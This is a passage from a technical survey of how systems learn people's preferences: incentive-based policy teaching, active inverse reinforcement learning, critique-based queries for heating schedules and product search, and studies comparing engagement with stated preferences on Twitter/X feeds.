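The retailer does much better if it always guesses the centroid, the average of all the reward functions that remain possible. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. A failed offer therefore eliminates at least that much, and the number of rounds is at most

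|S| · log_b(R_max/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e)

and |S| is the number of states. In the same example the limit is about 1,600 rounds. This is a huge improvement, but still far more offers than a retailer could make to one customer.

The centroid is also very hard to calculate exactly. The retailer can estimate it by averaging random points, but the work grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the size of the site multiplies the work by 64. Zhang and Parkes therefore suggest a quicker rule, which chooses the guess and incentive that leave the most slack in all the inequalities. The limit of 1,600 rounds doesn't apply to this rule, but in simulations of an advertiser trying to influence how a publisher arranged the links on its website, it needed about ten rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states. That is encouraging, but they report it in a footnote and leave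 out the experiments, again for lack of space.

*Policy teaching through reward function learning* (2009), a fuller paper by Zhang, Parkes and Chen, gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. In their companion paper, Zhang and Parkes show that finding the incentive whose result the interested party values most is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In their experiments there, they still usually found the best incentive in a few rounds.

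### Customers who make mistakes, change or bargain

These results depend on several assumptions. The incentive points add to the customer's own rewards, and she works out the best policy for the total. Her own rewards stay the same from one round to the next, and she doesn't think about how her behaviour will affect later offers. The retailer sees her whole policy, including what she would do on pages she never reaches, although Zhang and Parkes say that it can use samples of her behaviour instead.

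Zhang and Parkes accept that perfect planning, stable preferences and indifference to later offers are hard to guarantee, but say that mild violations aren't a major problem. They give the customer some time to adjust to each change, which makes perfect planning more plausible. But the algorithm never removes an inequality, so a single misleading observation has a lasting effect. Suppose her cost is 10 and she doesn't notice the offer of 12. The retailer concludes that her cost exceeds 12, offers 14, and pays 14 from then on. On a larger site, a mistake on one page might contradict what she does on another. No reward function would then satisfy all the inequalities, and the retailer would wrongly conclude that it couldn't get the behaviour it wanted. A response model that allows for errors avoids this, because an action that is unlikely under a reward function makes that function less probable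 without excluding it.

A customer who expects further offers has a reason to mislead the retailer. If her cost is 9 and she accepts the offer of 12, she gains 3 points on every purchase. If she refuses, the next offer is 14, which would gain her 5 points on every purchase after this one. Refusing is worthwhile if she values a point on her next purchase at more than 60% of a point on this one.

Zhang and Parkes reply that a simple rule can still teach such a person the desired policy if she is patient enough and the budget is large enough to make the policy attainable. They don't give the rule or a proof. Presumably patience helps because a patient customer has more to lose if the retailer holds back later rewards. Their reply addresses getting the behaviour, not learning the preference. In the example, the retailer gets its reviews at 14 points but wrongly believes that 12 would not have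 been enough.

### Changing the task to find the rewards

Amin and Singh treat finding the reward function as the goal in itself. They first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter runs a knockout tournament in which the person chooses between two states at a time, and this identifies her favourite. A similar tournament finds the state she likes least. For each remaining state, the experimenter offers her a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. This is the standard gamble from the first section, except that she answers by moving.

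Each experiment can test all the remaining states at once. By halving the range of α each time, the experimenter can find every reward to within ε on a scale from 0 to 1. With d states, the number of experiments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε).

Amin and Singh don't think anyone could really control an environment so completely, so they also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. The experimenter can still use walls to learn how much one place is worth to someone compared with another. In their example, someone prefers the nearer of two rewarding squares when it is four steps away and the other is eleven. If she discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, as in their experiments, the nearer square must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what the other is worth.

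They tested this in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. In each round, their greedy method considered ten random mazes and picked the one expected to rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. They measured the largest error in any square's estimated reward. With a single maze, the smallest error they got was more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's average error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the reward of a square worth 1, so the random methods could still miss one of those squares entirely. However, the simulated agent always planned perfectly, and the experimenter in this test saw what it would do from every square.

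*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds incentives to this approach. It divides a person's rewards into a part, θ, that stays the same across tasks and a known part specific to the current task. For example, a self-driving car could get a task reward for parking in a space, while θ would include the driver's wish not to box in the cars on either side.

If the experimenter can choose the tasks, it can give the person two options in every state: stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. θ(s) plus the task reward is at least 0 if she stays and at most 0 if she moves. This repeats the review example in every state at once. If each θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the task rewards come in known units, the experimenter also learns the size of her preferences,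 whereas walls in a maze can reveal only their proportions.

This speed requires each demonstration to show what she would do in every state. The experimenter also needs control over where her actions lead. If all her actions have the same result, her behaviour reveals nothing, even if the experimenter can vary the rewards. For example, if a news site offers two links to the same article, her choice between them reveals nothing about how much she likes the article, whatever points the site attaches to each.

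Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an order nobody chose. A program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates her own only when the program's is worse by more than ε. Each correction removes part of the space of possible values of θ. The program can't be sure of ever identifying θ, because the tasks may never test some of her preferences, but the number of corrections is limited to

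2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of unknown rewards. With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 1,065 corrections. No method could avoid a number that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case, so the experimenter gains a good deal from being able to choose the tasks.

### Designing environments with a belief about rewards

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) replaces the firm inequalities with a belief. Its response model has the same exponential form as the one Viappiani and Boutilier used for choices between items. Someone in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(cQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and then acting as well as possible. Because every action has some probability, one odd move doesn't rule anything out.

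They choose the next environment, T, by solving

max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)].

V*(R, T) is the most that any policy could earn in environment T if the reward function were R, V^π(R, T) is what policy π would earn there, and E_R is the average over the current belief about R. For each environment, the method finds the policy that loses least on average from not knowing the rewards, then chooses the environment where that loss is largest. This avoids using demonstrations to learn details that would never affect what to do. It also avoids mazes with no way through, since knowing the rewards there wouldn't help anyone earn more. But the formula measures how much the missing knowledge matters in an environment, not how much a demonstration there would reveal, so the chosen environment may not be the most informative one.

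One test used a maze with three goals, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The program could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes of its own choosing, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some had no way through.

The advantage was less consistent in larger tests with a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that hop, run or swim. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The researchers then used the learned rewards to train a new policy in environments where they had never observed the expert, with extra walls, altered gravity or different bodies. A score of 100 means that the new policy did as well as the expert, and 0 that it did no better than random actions:

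| Task | Environments chosen by the method | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Demonstrations in several environments generally gave better results than those in one, but choosing the environments carefully was not clearly better than choosing them at random, except perhaps in the maze. Random choice scored slightly higher for the hopping and running bodies. On Swimmer, a program that copied the expert's actions without learning any rewards scored 130, because the changes to the environment hardly affected it. A designer with a limited budget might therefore start by varying the environment at random, then check whether more careful choices improve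 the results.

### A car that tests other drivers

Self-driving cars have traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid, which makes them defensive and hard for other drivers to read, according to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. A human driver who wants to change lanes may edge towards the next lane and see whether the car there makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a simulated car to do something similar to find out whether another driver was paying attention.

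The car starts with a belief about whether the driver is attentive or distracted. For each possible movement, it predicts how each kind of driver would react, and it favors movements that would produce clearly different reactions. Its objective is information gain, plus a weighted term for ordinary driving goals such as avoiding collisions. After each reaction, it updates its belief and plans again. The car tested the driver in three ways that nobody had programmed: it nudged into her lane on a highway, braked slightly in front of her, and inched forward at an intersection.

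Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried all three situations in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some drives they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The researchers compared the active car with a passive one that updated its belief in the same way but didn't plan its movements to test the driver. Across both cars, the average estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones, which is evidence that testing the driver helped. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

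The experiment had only eight participants, so such a small p-value probably reflects many readings from each drive, which are not independent. The comparison also favours the active car. At the intersection, for example, the passive car stayed where it was, so drivers had little to react to. The experiment is still useful evidence that real people's reactions to a small, deliberate change can differ enough for a program to tell them apart.

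Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from recorded driving, then made a version for distracted drivers by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The model therefore represents a driver looking at her phone as someone who minds crashing less. This may predict her driving well enough, but attention isn't a preference, so it would be a mistake to read the weight as what she wants.

The car also had to limit its tests for safety. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane on the highway, braked less in front of them, and stopped or backed up at the intersection. Sadigh and colleagues didn't ask whether people minded being tested, and they acknowledge that a test could change the person, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies the same approach to groups.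 Reactions are likely to be harder to interpret there, because people respond to one another as well as to the test.

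## Asking users to critique parts of a policy

Watching what users do can be a slow way to learn what they prefer. Suppose a program controls the heating in someone's home and could save money by switching it off when electricity is expensive. To learn whether she minds a cool house, it could switch the heating off for an evening and see whether she turns it back on. If she minds, she might still do so on only 10% of such evenings, because she may be out or just put on a jumper. If she doesn't mind, suppose she would do so on 2%. Starting from even odds, the program would need 17 evenings without a reaction to lower the probability that she minds to 20%, which would take nearly two winters if electricity gets that expensive on ten evenings a winter. If the program asked her instead, a single "no, I don't mind" would lower the probability just as far, provided such answers are right four times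 in five.

Some preferences never show up in behaviour. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) gives the example of electricity prices that drop while the user is asleep. She can't take advantage of the lower price, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she would want to.

A system can avoid the wait by asking for a critique. It shows the user something, such as a flat to rent or a few hours of a heating schedule, and she says what is wrong with it.

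### Critiquing examples in product search

Researchers first worked this out for shopping, under the name example critiquing. The tool shows a few products, the user objects to something about them, and the tool searches again. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate it with a student who wants somewhere cheap, unfurnished and less than ten minutes from her university. These four of their seven options matter most:

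| Type | Rent (Swiss francs) | Minutes away | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
| Apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| Studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| Apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

The studio suits her best, but she starts by mentioning only the rent, so the tool shows her the room. She objects that it's furnished and gets the 600-franc apartment. She then objects to the distance. A tool that stores only the current example looks for something similar but closer, and finds the 800-franc apartment. When she says this is too expensive, it goes back to the 600-franc one, and this can repeat forever without her seeing the studio. A tool that stores all her critiques finds the studio after her second critique.

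The example also shows how a direct question can do harm. If the tool begins by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may have no preference but say "apartment" because she thinks apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. That answer counts against the studio. Viappiani and colleagues call such a request a means objective, something a person asks for because she believes it goes with what she really wants.

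The tool stores each critique as a soft constraint, a function that penalises an option according to how badly it violates the preference. If someone wants at least 30 square metres but could accept slightly less, the penalty for a flat of x square metres is 0 above 30, 0.2(30 − x) between 25 and 30, and 1 below 25. The tool can then add up each option's penalties and show the options with the lowest totals.

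People tend to critique only what the examples bring to mind. If every laptop on the screen weighs three kilograms, a buyer may never say that she wants a light one. In *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, Pu, Viappiani and Faltings therefore reserve some places on the screen for products that would become the best match if the user stated one more preference. Suppose someone has asked only for a cheap flight, and the two best matches cost 200 and 250 but leave from a distant airport. Their method also suggests two flights at 400 from the airport near her home, but not one at 900, because few additional preferences would make it the best choice. These suggestions resemble implicit queries, but the user responds by deliberately stating a preference.

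They tested the idea on a student housing site. In an online trial with 63 active users, people who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to those they started with, compared with 0.65 for the others. The researchers also had 40 students search with both versions and then read through all 100 listings to pick the one they truly liked best. Accuracy is the share whose choice with the tool matched that pick:

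| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The rise from 45% to 80% is partly due to students having a second attempt, though the other group did not improve on its second attempt. Comparing only the first searches removes this effect and shows a 27-point gap between the groups. That gap is large, but with about 20 students in each group, it is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

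Most shopping sites use forms instead, where the customer specifies everything at once. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) reports a separate user study in which example critiquing was almost three times as accurate as filling in a form and took only slightly more effort.

### Four ways to answer a question about a schedule

A flat is a single item, but a policy covers every situation that might arise, and nobody can look it all over. The system can show a fragment of it instead. Suppose that an hour of heating costs 30 cents before 6 pm and 80 cents afterwards, and the program proposes this for a winter evening:

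| Hour starting | Heating |
|---|---|
| 5 pm | On |
| 6 pm | Off |
| 7 pm | Off |

The user could mark a step as bad, choose between this schedule and another, name the right action for one step, or correct a feature of the plan ("it should be at least 20 degrees when I'm home"). The system learns something different about her reward function, R, from each kind of answer. In the table below, V is the total reward from a schedule. As before, Q(s, a) includes both immediate and later rewards, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes.

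| Answer | What follows if she makes no mistakes | A likelihood that allows for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| "Off at 6 pm is bad" | Some other action at 6 pm has a higher Q | 1 − Pr(off), where Pr(a) is proportional to e^(λQ(s,a)) |
| "I prefer schedule B to schedule A" | V(B) ≥ V(A) | 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V(B) − V(A)))) |
| "On at 6 pm" | Q(s, on) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a | Pr(on), from the same formula |
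| "At least 20 degrees when I'm home" | R includes a penalty below 20 degrees when she is home | Depends on the size of the penalty, which is still unknown |

When the only options are "on" and "off", marking one as bad is the same as naming the other. With five temperature settings, naming the right one gives four inequalities, while marking one as bad shows only that at least one of the other four is better. Correcting a feature can help most if the system's model had no term for whether anyone is home, because more labels can't teach a model a distinction it can't represent.

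Let A be the proposed schedule and B the same schedule with the heating also on at 6 pm. If an hour of warmth is worth w dollars to her, B adds w and costs $0.80 more, so V(B) − V(A) = w − 0.80. If she chooses B and never makes mistakes, w is at least $0.80. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to w being $1.20 or $0.40, and λ = 5. She would choose B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Choosing B therefore raises the probability that w is $1.20 from 50% to 88%.

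### What "bad" refers to

Marking a step as bad takes almost no effort, but the mark can mean several things. If she marks "off at 6 pm", she may object to the action itself, because the boiler bangs when it shuts down and wakes the baby. She may instead object to the state it led to, a cold dining room at 7 pm, or to a later one, a house so cold by bedtime that she can't sleep.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the difficulty as a confusion between immediate reward and long-term value. People can call a state good because it makes other good states reachable, or bad because it leads to bad ones. In the notation above, a user who criticizes an action may be reporting a low R(s, a) or a low Q(s, a).

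The difference affects what the system does next. If it reads her mark as a low reward for switching off at 6 pm, it will avoid switching off then, even on evenings when the house would stay warm anyway. If it reads the mark as a complaint about the cold at 7 pm, it could heat the house to 23 degrees at 5 pm, while electricity is cheap, and still switch off at 6. That plan would solve the dinner problem but wake the baby, and it might leave the bedroom cold.

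Showing her that second plan would help separate the explanations. Suppose all three are equally likely. She would mark "off at 6 pm" as bad again with probability 0.9 if the cause is the noise, 0.1 if it is the cold at dinner, and 0.5 if it is the cold at bedtime, since she might then mark a later hour instead. If she leaves the step unmarked, the probabilities become 7% for the noise, 60% for the cold at dinner, and 33% for the cold at bedtime.

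Letting her mark a whole segment, say from 6 pm to bedtime, doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the system treats every step in a bad segment as bad, it will also penalise harmless ones, such as turning off the light in an empty hall. It is safer to infer only that the segment's total reward is low, but then the system needs other, overlapping segments to find which steps are responsible. It can also ask whether she means the action, the temperature afterwards or the rest of the evening, though that gives her one more question to answer.

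### Asking only what could change the plan

A heating system with 50 combinations of situation and action has 50 rewards to learn, but many make no difference to what it should do. Regan and Boutilier choose questions by minimax regret. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the user's true rewards. As the system doesn't know those rewards, it considers every reward function r in the set 𝓡 that fits her answers so far, and picks the policy whose worst case is least bad:

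min_π max_{r ∈ 𝓡} [max_π′ V_r(π′) − V_r(π)].

In the heating example, suppose w could be anything from 20 cents to $1.20, and the system must decide whether to heat for an hour at 80 cents. Heating could waste up to 60 cents, and not heating could lose up to 40 cents, so the system leaves the heating off. Then it asks whether an hour of warmth is worth at least 70 cents to her, the middle of the range. If she says no, leaving the heating off is right, and the system doesn't need to know w more precisely. If she says yes, it switches the heating on and can lose at most 10 cents.

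When many rewards are unknown, the system has to decide which to ask about. Regan and Boutilier tested two rules for this. The first always halves the widest remaining range. The second gives more weight to situations that arise often, either under the current policy or under the policy that would beat it by most in the worst case. They ran both on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the second rule, the system found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that it had an optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the total width of the ranges was still 68% of what it had been at the start. The first rule reduced the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. On a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the second rule asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

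The answers in these tests came from a simulation and were always correct. A real user would have to say whether an immediate reward exceeds some number, without counting anything that follows it. Regan and Boutilier leave that problem open, but suggest asking users to compare trajectories instead, or summaries of how often important events happen in each. For a heating schedule, a user comparing summaries might choose between two cold evenings a month and a bill that is $15 higher.

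*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, a later paper by Regan and Boutilier, is about doing these calculations fast enough to use between questions. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often it reaches them, so an answer that compares two policies or two trajectories gives a linear inequality on the rewards. After each answer, the system can discard every policy that is no longer the best for any remaining reward function, and it stops asking when the worst-case regret is small enough. As with Zhang and Parkes's incentives, though, one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the user's true rewards if the system treats the inequalities as certain.

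### Asking for the right action

People often know what they want a machine to do but can't give reasons or numbers. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) describes a program that asks an expert for the correct action, but only when acting alone looks too risky. The program keeps a sample of possible models of its task, each with its own rewards and best action. For each action, it calculates the loss from taking that action instead of the model's best one, averaged over the models. If even the smallest average loss is greater than the penalty for asking, the program asks.

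In the heating example, suppose the program gives a 30% probability to w = $1.20 and 70% to w = 40 cents. Leaving the heating off loses 40 cents in the first case, or 12 cents on average. Switching it on loses 40 cents in the second, or 28 cents on average. The program should ask if interrupting her costs less than 12 cents. This rule counts only how much the answer improves the present decision, not later ones, so the program will ask too seldom when the same choice comes up every evening.

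Doshi-Velez and colleagues also allow for wrong answers. In their tests they assumed an error rate of 30%, so a model that would have chosen the expert's action gets a weight of 0.7 and a model that wouldn't gets 0.3. One answer shifts the odds between two such models by a factor of 2.3, and three answers in the same direction shift them by a factor of 12.7. This keeps a single wrong answer from ruling out a correct model. It also makes the calculation easier, because treating answers as firm constraints would soon eliminate almost every model in the sample.

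They compared this program with one that never asks on six standard test problems, the largest with 26 states. Neither program received any rewards directly. The one that asked performed fairly steadily from the start, because the expert's answers made up for what it had not yet learned, and it generally asked less as it learned. This expert was also simulated. The program that never asked nearly caught up on one problem. Inferring rewards was the hardest part of the calculation, and it began to be intractable for larger problems.

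The method suits a heating system in one respect, since "on" is an easy answer to give. But it assumes that the expert has seen everything the program has done and observed. A homeowner who gets the question on her phone at work may not know that the house is already warm.

### Comparing short trajectories

Choosing between two short plans is easier than naming the best action out of many. One method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) roughly picks the plans that differ most. It samples reward functions that fit the user's earlier answers, finds the best policy for each, and asks about a starting point from which those policies soon lead to very different places. Another of their methods picks the question expected to change the system's belief the most.

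*Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) gives an example in which the first of Wilson and colleagues' methods leads to a less useful question. In a driving simulation, a car approaches another car in the middle lane. The person may want to avoid collisions, with or without preferring a particular lane, or may be a reckless driver who enjoys collisions. The method has the person compare the left-hand and right-hand paths because they are furthest apart. The answer reveals a preference between lanes, but comparing the middle path with either side would reveal whether the person wants to hit the other car, which matters far more.

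Zhang and colleagues start from the decision that the system has to make. They adapt a theorem by Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) to show that no question with k possible answers is better than a well-chosen set of k policies. Their method then has three steps:

1. Start with the policy that does best on average under the current belief. Add one policy at a time, each chosen to improve most on those already in the set. With two policies, the result is worth at least 75% as much as the best possible pair.
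2. Because people can't compare whole policies, generate short trajectories from various starting points.
3. Ask about the starting point whose trajectories would best predict which of the policies she would have chosen.

They tested this on a grid where a simulated robot collected rocks for an operator who wanted only some of them. When the robot could ask one question with two options, their method did better than both of Wilson and colleagues' methods, especially if some rocks were worth much more than others. The advantage shrank with more options. Over many questions in a row, the method based on changes in belief could be better, because it roughly halves the possibilities with each question.

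Short trajectories raise another problem, because some of their consequences come after they end. Suppose the heating system shows her two plans for 4 to 6 pm, when she is out. One warms the empty house at a cost of 60 cents, and the other leaves the heating off. She will choose "off" if she considers only those two hours, but she may choose to heat if she thinks about coming home to a warm house without paying the evening price. A system that assumes she adds up only the rewards within the two hours would then infer that warming an empty house is worth more than 60 cents to her.

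For this reason, Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the operator picks the trajectory most like what she would do herself. In their experiments, the simulated operator follows that rule exactly and the robot's model of her responses is correct, so the results don't show whether people answer this way. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of an incorrect model to future work.

An interface could also bring the user's answers closer to what the model predicts. It could tell her to judge only the two hours on the screen, or show how the rest of the evening would go under each plan. Either would make her answers easier to interpret, but a closer fit doesn't prove that the system has learned what she wants. If the screen displays a total score for each plan and she picks the higher, her answers will fit the model perfectly, but the system will learn nothing new from them. To check, the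 designer could ask her some questions without the instructions, using plans the system hasn't learned from, and see whether the learned rewards predict her choices.

### Letting people try a change before they judge it

All these questions require people to imagine what a plan would be like, which they can get wrong. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, give the example of software that suggests parts of words as someone types. People who have never used it may expect to dislike it and then like it, or the reverse.

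Hui and Boutilier had people use an interface before judging it. Their test case was a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests text styles for highlighting a phrase. There were 18 combinations of icons shown (one, five or ten), steps saved (zero, two or four) and help the user needed (a lot or little). To measure a combination's utility, they used a yes-or-no version of the standard gamble. A participant did ten highlighting tasks with that combination and another ten in which, for instance, seven had the best combination and three the worst, in random order. Then she said which set she preferred. If she preferred the mixture, the utility of the combination being measured was at most 0.7 for her.

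Eight people answered this way, while 13 others answered similar questions from descriptions and screenshots. Hui and Boutilier report that experience helped people understand the gambles and appreciate how the toolbar's help adds up over a series of tasks. They conclude that experience gives a more accurate picture of how people weigh one feature against another. That is plausible, since a 70% chance of a good toolbar is easier to judge after using ten toolbars, seven of them good, than from a description. But different people answered the two versions, and the groups were small, so any difference in their average utilities could be partly due to who was in each group.

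The method is slow. Each answer takes 20 tasks. The best and worst combinations define the ends of the scale, which leaves 16 to measure. Finding the value of each to the nearest tenth by repeated halving takes three or four answers, so measuring all 16 separately would take roughly 1,000 tasks per person. Hui and Boutilier also tried two quicker hybrids, and one closely approximated the full method in much less time. They propose running such studies in advance to find out what types of user exist, so that a working system only has to recognise each user's type.

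Perrault and Boutilier build the effect of experience into the system's planning. In their model, a question takes the user less effort and gets a more accurate answer if she is in the situation it concerns, or was recently. The heating system might ask how much money she would need to save to accept a temperature one degree warmer for an hour. She can judge that easily on a hot afternoon, but in January she would be guessing.

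The system may therefore have a reason to change the temperature just to ask about it. They give a simple example of how much this can matter. Suppose one of ten settings is worth 1 to the user in each period and the others are worth nothing, but the system can find out which only by moving to a special state, at a penalty of 1, and asking there. With γ = 0.9, the expected total discounted value is 1 if the system never asks and 7.3 if it goes and asks.

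Such a change resembles an implicit query, but the system then asks the user about it instead of interpreting her reaction. In tests that combined real and synthetic data, their system earned more reward than several simpler ones. Those tests show that planning around experience helps if experience makes answers easier to give and more accurate. That assumption needs evidence from people, and Hui and Boutilier's small study offers some support for it.

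### Critiques and implicit queries compared

| | Critique | Implicit query |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | She has to stop, look and answer, and trying a change first takes much longer | Little or none, though she may get a worse page or a colder room for a while |
| Noise | Ambiguous labels, wrong guesses about unfamiliar situations, a different idea of what the question covers | Position, habit, interruptions, not noticing the change |
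| Awareness | She knows that her answer will affect the system, so she can explain it or slant it | She may not know that her reaction counts as an answer |
| Rare situations | The system can describe or simulate them | The system has to wait for them or create them |

The advantage of critiques in the last row is greatest when a mistake would be serious. A caregiver in the Alzheimer's example could reject a confusing prompt before any patient hears it, and a homeowner can say what the heating should do if the temperature outside falls to −20 degrees. Her answer may be poor if she has never experienced such cold, but trying out a heating setting in those conditions to see how she reacts could burst the pipes.

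For everyday choices, the heating system could use behaviour to decide what to ask about. If she turns the heating up at 7 pm on two evenings in one week, it could show her the schedule from 5 to 8 pm and ask which step to change. Her answer could show whether she turned it up because the house was cold at dinner or because a visitor happened to come twice.

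## Checking whether behaviour shows what users want

Suppose the news site has corrected its click data for how often people look at each place on the page, and can now predict quite accurately what a reader will open. It could still be wrong about what she wants. She may open some stories on impulse and later regret it. The site's tests may have changed her tastes, or she may skip stories she likes so the site won't send her more like them.

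### Impulse and considered preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a website to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, although the guest may have hoped he would take it away. Their model shows how a site can make the same mistake even if its designers only want to make users happy.

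In the model, a person goes through a feed one item at a time. While she is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to her on average. It also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Once she has had enough she would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next without really deciding to. She gets nothing from these extra items and still loses W on each. The average number of items in a visit, E[T], and the average net value of the visit to her, E[S], are

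E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when she is interested and the second covers the time after that. If E[S] would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. With W = 1 and invented numbers for the rest, four feeds might compare like this:

| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
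| Daily briefing | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gossip clips | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Documentary series | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded tutorial | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If the site replaces the briefing with gossip clips, visits become two and a half times as long and lose three quarters of their value. Visits for the documentary series last as long as visits for the clips but are worth ten times as much. The padded tutorial has no impulsive appeal and keeps people only because they need a long time to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed that holds people longest is worth less to them than the best available feed, it either has more impulsive appeal than the best feed or keeps them interested for longer with items of lower value.

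The site may get no warning of trouble from the length of visits. If it keeps raising the impulsive appeal of the clips, visits grow longer until p reaches 0.8, where they average six items and are worth nothing to her. If p rises further, she stops coming.

A different change to the page could distinguish the clips from the documentaries. Suppose the site pauses after the third item, and the pause always gives people a chance to decide whether to go on. Among people who would otherwise have continued to a fourth item, about 78% of those watching gossip clips would leave, and none of those watching documentaries would. Results from a real pause would be less clear, since some people would leave out of annoyance. The pause also wouldn't reveal that the tutorial is padded, because people watching it still want to continue.

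In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preferences differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

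Overall, users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and its political tweets also expressed much more anger. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological feed. So engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. A site that checked only the overall average would miss this difference.

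A newer study found a wider gap, although its measure was less direct. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted had a weak negative correlation with users' own values, at −0.15. Someone who values tradition may still want to read posts that don't express it, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that the ranking served people badly.

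Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. The posts people liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the researchers had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people. About 65 of those would be replies if the share was 6.8%, as in their engagement data. As a precaution, a site could still fit a separate response model to each kind of action, so that an angry reply doesn't count as a strong like.

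### Stated preferences can be wrong too

Economists have usually trusted what people choose more than what they say. As Milli and colleagues note, people's answers may not predict what they do, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who says in a survey that she wants more foreign news may be describing the kind of reader she would like to be. People also get tired of answering questions, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own survey, which asked each person about roughly twenty tweets.

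Following stated preferences can also have unwelcome effects. When Milli and colleagues reranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the resulting feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have included more civil posts from the other side.

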